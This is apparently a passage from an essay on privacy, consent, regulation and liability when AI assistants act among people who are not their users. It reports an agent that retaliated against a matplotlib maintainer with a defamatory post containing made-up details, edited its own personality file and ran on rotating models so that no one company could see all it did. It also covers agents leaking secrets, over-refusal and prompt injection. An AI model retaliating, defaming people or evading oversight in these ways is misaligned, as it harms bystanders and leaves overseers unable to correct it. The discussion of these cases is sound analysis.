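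Private contexts protect secrets well, since a model can't repeat what it never received, but they also remove information the assistant could have used. Suppose Ana wants the flat warm because she's ill and hasn't told Ben. If the assistant keeps her context out of the decision, it will treat her request as an ordinary preference, but if it uses that context, it may keep refusing Ben's requests until he guesses the reason.

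Current models do not reliably keep such secrets by themselves. In *MAGPIE* (2025), Gurusha Juneja and colleagues wrote 200 tasks in which agents representing different parties had to work together and private information mattered to the outcome. GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1% of the sensitive information and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 50.7%, even though the researchers had explicitly told them not to reveal it and nobody was attacking them. Newer models may do better, but these rates are a strong reason to separate the contexts in the harness.

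Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, study the related problem of an agent that represents one party and talks separately to another whose interests may differ, such as a vendor. In their test, PrincipalBench, the other party probes for information and presses for concessions, and the agent also fails if it becomes so guarded that it refuses its own user's reasonable requests. The test has 75 conversations in six categories, or about 12 per category, so a score of 50% in one category would have a margin of error of about 28 percentage points either way.

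Loyalty to the user is the right standard when the assistant negotiates Ana's internet bill, but not when it controls the heating she shares with Ben, because it would help her get the better of him. The assistant therefore has to know whether it's dealing with an opponent or with someone it also serves, which the wording of a request often won't reveal.

### Recording a guest

A dinner guest can't consent to a camera they haven't noticed. The usual way to alert people is a small light, like the one that comes on when Meta's camera glasses are recording. In October 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that a hobbyist was disabling the light for $60. Techdirt mentioned in July 2026 that more men were using the glasses to film women without their consent.

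Even an accurate indicator light would be of limited use on an assistant that watches all day. The light would always be on, so people would soon stop noticing it. It also wouldn't show a guest whether the assistant discards each image after a second or saves a note about them for years.

The problem is spreading beyond the home, since an assistant worn outdoors can record people who have never met its user. In September 2026, Meta said that Muse was coming to its glasses and presented Muse Charm, a keychain-sized device for using the agent without a phone, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026).

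In Ana's kitchen, a guest mode would help more than a light. The assistant would keep working but save nothing about anyone except its users. The assistant can't switch this mode on automatically without examining everyone's face or voice to find out who isn't a user. A shutter over the lens or a switch by the door avoids this. Guests may feel rude using either, so Ana should mention the camera before they arrive.

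### Writing to people who expect Ana

If Ana reads and approves an email her assistant has written to Carla, Carla is more or less hearing from Ana. If the assistant sends it without Ana's review, Carla may reply with something she would tell only Ana, such as that she's late because of a hospital appointment. The assistant then reads this and may store it. A first line such as "Sent by Ana's assistant, which will also read your reply" would let Carla decide what to write.

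Users have a reason to leave such a line out. In 13 experiments, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI for their work (*The Transparency Dilemma*, 2025). Ana might well switch the label off if she could, so it works better as a fixed part of the product than as an optional setting.

A separate address makes the assistant easier to recognise. OpenAI plans to let users copy their dot into an email thread to find a time that suits everyone, and the others could then see it among the recipients. Meetings are less transparent, because the company wants dots to take notes and answer their users' questions without showing the other participants the answers. A class action filed in August 2025 already accuses Otter.ai, whose software attends meetings, of recording participants who had no account with the company and hadn't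 agreed to be recorded.

Carla also needs a way to stop the messages. Obeying a stranger's email is normally dangerous because of prompt injection, but a request to be left alone only reduces what the assistant does. The harness could accept "please don't send me automated messages" from Carla while ignoring "please send me the guest list". Her request should affect only messages to her own address. Otherwise, someone could use such a request to keep the assistant from warning Ana or anyone else.

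### Shared virtual spaces and the matplotlib case

A chat group, a document or a code project usually has an owner, rules and somebody who can remove people. Website owners can object too. Amazon refused Muse access to its shop and told users that "unauthorized AI" violates its conditions of use, ABC News reports. But these powers apply only within the space, and a case from February 2026 shows how much an agent can do outside it.

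Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. Its volunteer maintainers had received so much poor AI-generated code that they required every contribution to involve a human who could show that they understood the changes. An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun nevertheless submitted a small performance improvement for a task labeled "good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, closed the pull request. He later explained that the project had reserved the task for new programmers and that the code wasn't good enough anyway, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*.

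The agent replied by publishing an attack of about 1,100 words on its own blog. According to Shambaugh's account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), the agent searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, searched the internet for personal information about him, and presented made-up details as facts. The post called him insecure and prejudiced and suggested that he feared competition from AI.

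Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the people who commented online took the agent's side. This is his impression, not a survey result, but the post evidently convinced some readers. In an unrelated AI error, the technology magazine *Ars Technica* then covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. The magazine retracted the article, and its reporter apologised. In a follow-up on The Shamblog, Shambaugh contrasts this with the agent's case, in which he had nobody to hold responsible at that point.

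A few days later, an anonymous person came forward as the operator and called the project a "social experiment". In his account, summarised in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he told the agent to check GitHub regularly, find projects and submit code, then gave it little guidance. He says he didn't ask for the post or read it before it was published. The agent ran on several companies' models in turn, so that no single company could see everything it did.

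Shambaugh's activity data partly support this. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours into that period. Hardly anyone could have done that by hand. But the data can't rule out that somebody sent the agent one instruction shortly before the post. Shambaugh believes the operator on this point, though the main evidence is still the operator's own statement.

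The operator also hasn't explained why he let the agent run for six more days after the post appeared. The agent's personality file told it to have strong opinions and not to "stand down", but the agent was allowed to edit this file, and the operator says he can't tell which model added or changed some of those lines. It's unknown how much of the aggressive wording he wrote himself.

The file contained instructions not to be an "asshole" and not to leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". These limits were vague, and they were instructed rather than enforced. An enforced rule that the agent must ask before publishing anything about a named person would have given the operator a chance to read the text first. Shambaugh could refuse the agent's code, but he had no control over its blog. He could only ask the operator to shut it down, and for the first few days he didn't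 know whom to ask.

### Data protection at home and at work

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and the UK's version of it both exempt "purely personal or household activity". A kitchen camera whose images only its owner uses probably falls under this exemption. But in *Ryneš* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice decided that a man couldn't rely on the exemption for a security camera on his house because it also filmed the public footpath outside. By the same reasoning, glasses that record strangers in the street seem harder to exempt than a kitchen camera.

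The exemption protects Ana but not the company behind her assistant. A company that decides how to use Ben's data needs its own legal basis, and Ben can ask it for a copy, object to the use or request deletion. His walnut allergy is health data, which the company usually can't use without his explicit consent or one of a few specific exceptions. Ana's acceptance of the terms of service doesn't count as his consent. To use his rights, Ben first has to find out that the company has his data, and the company has to work out which of the people named Ben in its records he is.

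An employer can't use the household exemption. European regulators also consider that employees can seldom consent freely, because their employer has power over them. The employer therefore usually needs another legal basis and has to tell staff what it collects and why. In 2020, Hamburg's regulator fined the clothing company H&M €35.3 million because managers at a service centre in Nuremberg had kept notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs. An office assistant that saves useful facts about colleagues could build up a similar file without anyone deciding to create one.

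Wiretapping laws are the main laws on recording conversations in the United States. Federal law generally allows recording if one participant consents, while California and some other states require everyone's consent for confidential conversations. A proactive assistant can fail to meet even the federal standard. Ana's consent counts only while she is part of the conversation, so if she leaves the kitchen and the assistant keeps recording Ben and a guest, it may be recording without any participant's consent.

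### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know by the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

If a dot wrote to Carla from its own address, OpenAI would have to make sure that she was informed. It's less clear what applies to an email that the dot drafts and Ana approves, because Carla is then arguably interacting with Ana. Ana has no duty under the Act as long as she uses the assistant privately. This exception may also free some hobbyists from a separate duty to label AI-written text on matters of public interest. MJ Rathbun's operator might not have had to label the attack even if that duty had already applied in February.

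Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a general law on human oversight. It requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, watch for signs of malfunction, avoid relying on it automatically, disregard its output and stop it. It applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or law enforcement. An assistant that buys groceries isn't high-risk, but an office assistant could be if the employer uses it to evaluate employees or assign work based on their behaviour.

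The EU has also postponed these duties, which were due to start applying in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, Article 14 provides a stop button for the overseer but not for Ben.

### Who pays for an order nobody requested

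Ana will usually have to pay for the second lasagne. Nearly all US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, under which software can form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. Similarly, under the law on human agents, an employee who ignores a spending limit can still bind the employer if the seller had good reason to believe the employee was authorised. An order from Ana's account with her card gives the shop such a reason. Courts haven't settled whether this holds every time an AI assistant exceeds its permissions.

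Consumer law may let Ana reverse the purchase. In the UK and the EU, buyers can return most online orders within 14 days without giving a reason, but not food that spoils quickly. The shop can't demand £19 from Ben, because he isn't a party to the contract. Whether he owes Ana his usual half depends on what they have agreed.

An assistant's messages are likely to count as the user's own too, at least in business. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

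US courts are taking a similar view of computer intrusion. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that when an agent accesses a computer, the law treats a person as the one accessing it, Techdirt reports. Deciding which person is difficult. If Muse entered a website that had banned it, the person could be the user who wanted something from the site or the company that built and runs Muse.

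Defamation is harder because liability often depends on what somebody knew. In the US, a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses the activist Robby Starbuck's lawsuit against Google over statements by its AI tools, which tests a new theory of how to prove actual malice. MJ Rathbun's operator says he never read the post, so it would be difficult to show that he knew it contained falsehoods. A private person usually needs to prove only negligence, and letting an agent publish attacks unsupervised for days looks fairly negligent. No court has ruled on the matplotlib case, though, and Shambaugh would first have to identify the operator.

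If a robot injures Ben, he may be able to claim compensation directly from the manufacturer. The EU's new product liability rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and they treat software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The rules cover injuries and damaged belongings, but not money lost on unwanted groceries.

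### Do warnings shift responsibility to the user?

ChatGPT displays a warning that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Critics see such warnings as a way for companies to shift blame to users. The company chooses the model and the default settings, and it gains when people let the assistant do more. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how people end up taking the blame for automated systems over which they had little control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Ana could be blamed in this way for actions she approved, even though she can't inspect the model and often sees only what the assistant shows her.

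The companies can reply that besides warning users, they require approvals and limit what the assistant can do. Zuckerberg says that Meta will also offer a version of Muse in which even Meta can't access the information in someone's agent. The companies can also fairly point out that only Ana can know that Ben pays half the bill or that Tom from the letting agency shouldn't hear about dinner. If companies were liable for every mistake of this kind, they would probably make assistants ask about everything, and people would stop reading the requests.

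This reply works better for harm to Ana than for harm to Ben, because she saw the warning, chose the settings and gets the benefit, none of which is true of Ben. Meta's planned version would protect Ana's information, which may include a good deal about Ben, from Meta. It would not protect Ben from Ana or her assistant.

A US court has nevertheless given weight to a warning in a case brought by a bystander. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for the company, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors and the journalist, who soon established that the claim was false, had no good reason to take it as fact. That reasoning seems sensible when the only reader has seen the warning, but it would be much less convincing for an email that an assistant sends to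 Ben's employer, who has seen no warning.

A better test of responsibility is who could have prevented the mistake. If the assistant ignored a £40 limit, the developer should answer for it. If Ben asked Ana to turn the camera away and she didn't, Ana should answer for it. If Ana approved a request that left out the important fact, the developer should answer for it, because the developer decided what the request would show.

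It works less well for software like OpenClaw, which people run on their own computers with models they can swap. Shambaugh points out that no company can shut such agents down. He wants operators to be liable for what their agents do, agents to be traceable to their operators, and platforms to enforce both. Someone planning harassment would try to evade registration, and people with good reasons for anonymity would lose some of it. But the agent MJ Rathbun needed a GitHub account to submit its code. If GitHub had known who was behind the account, Shambaugh could have got a complaint to the operator on the first day.
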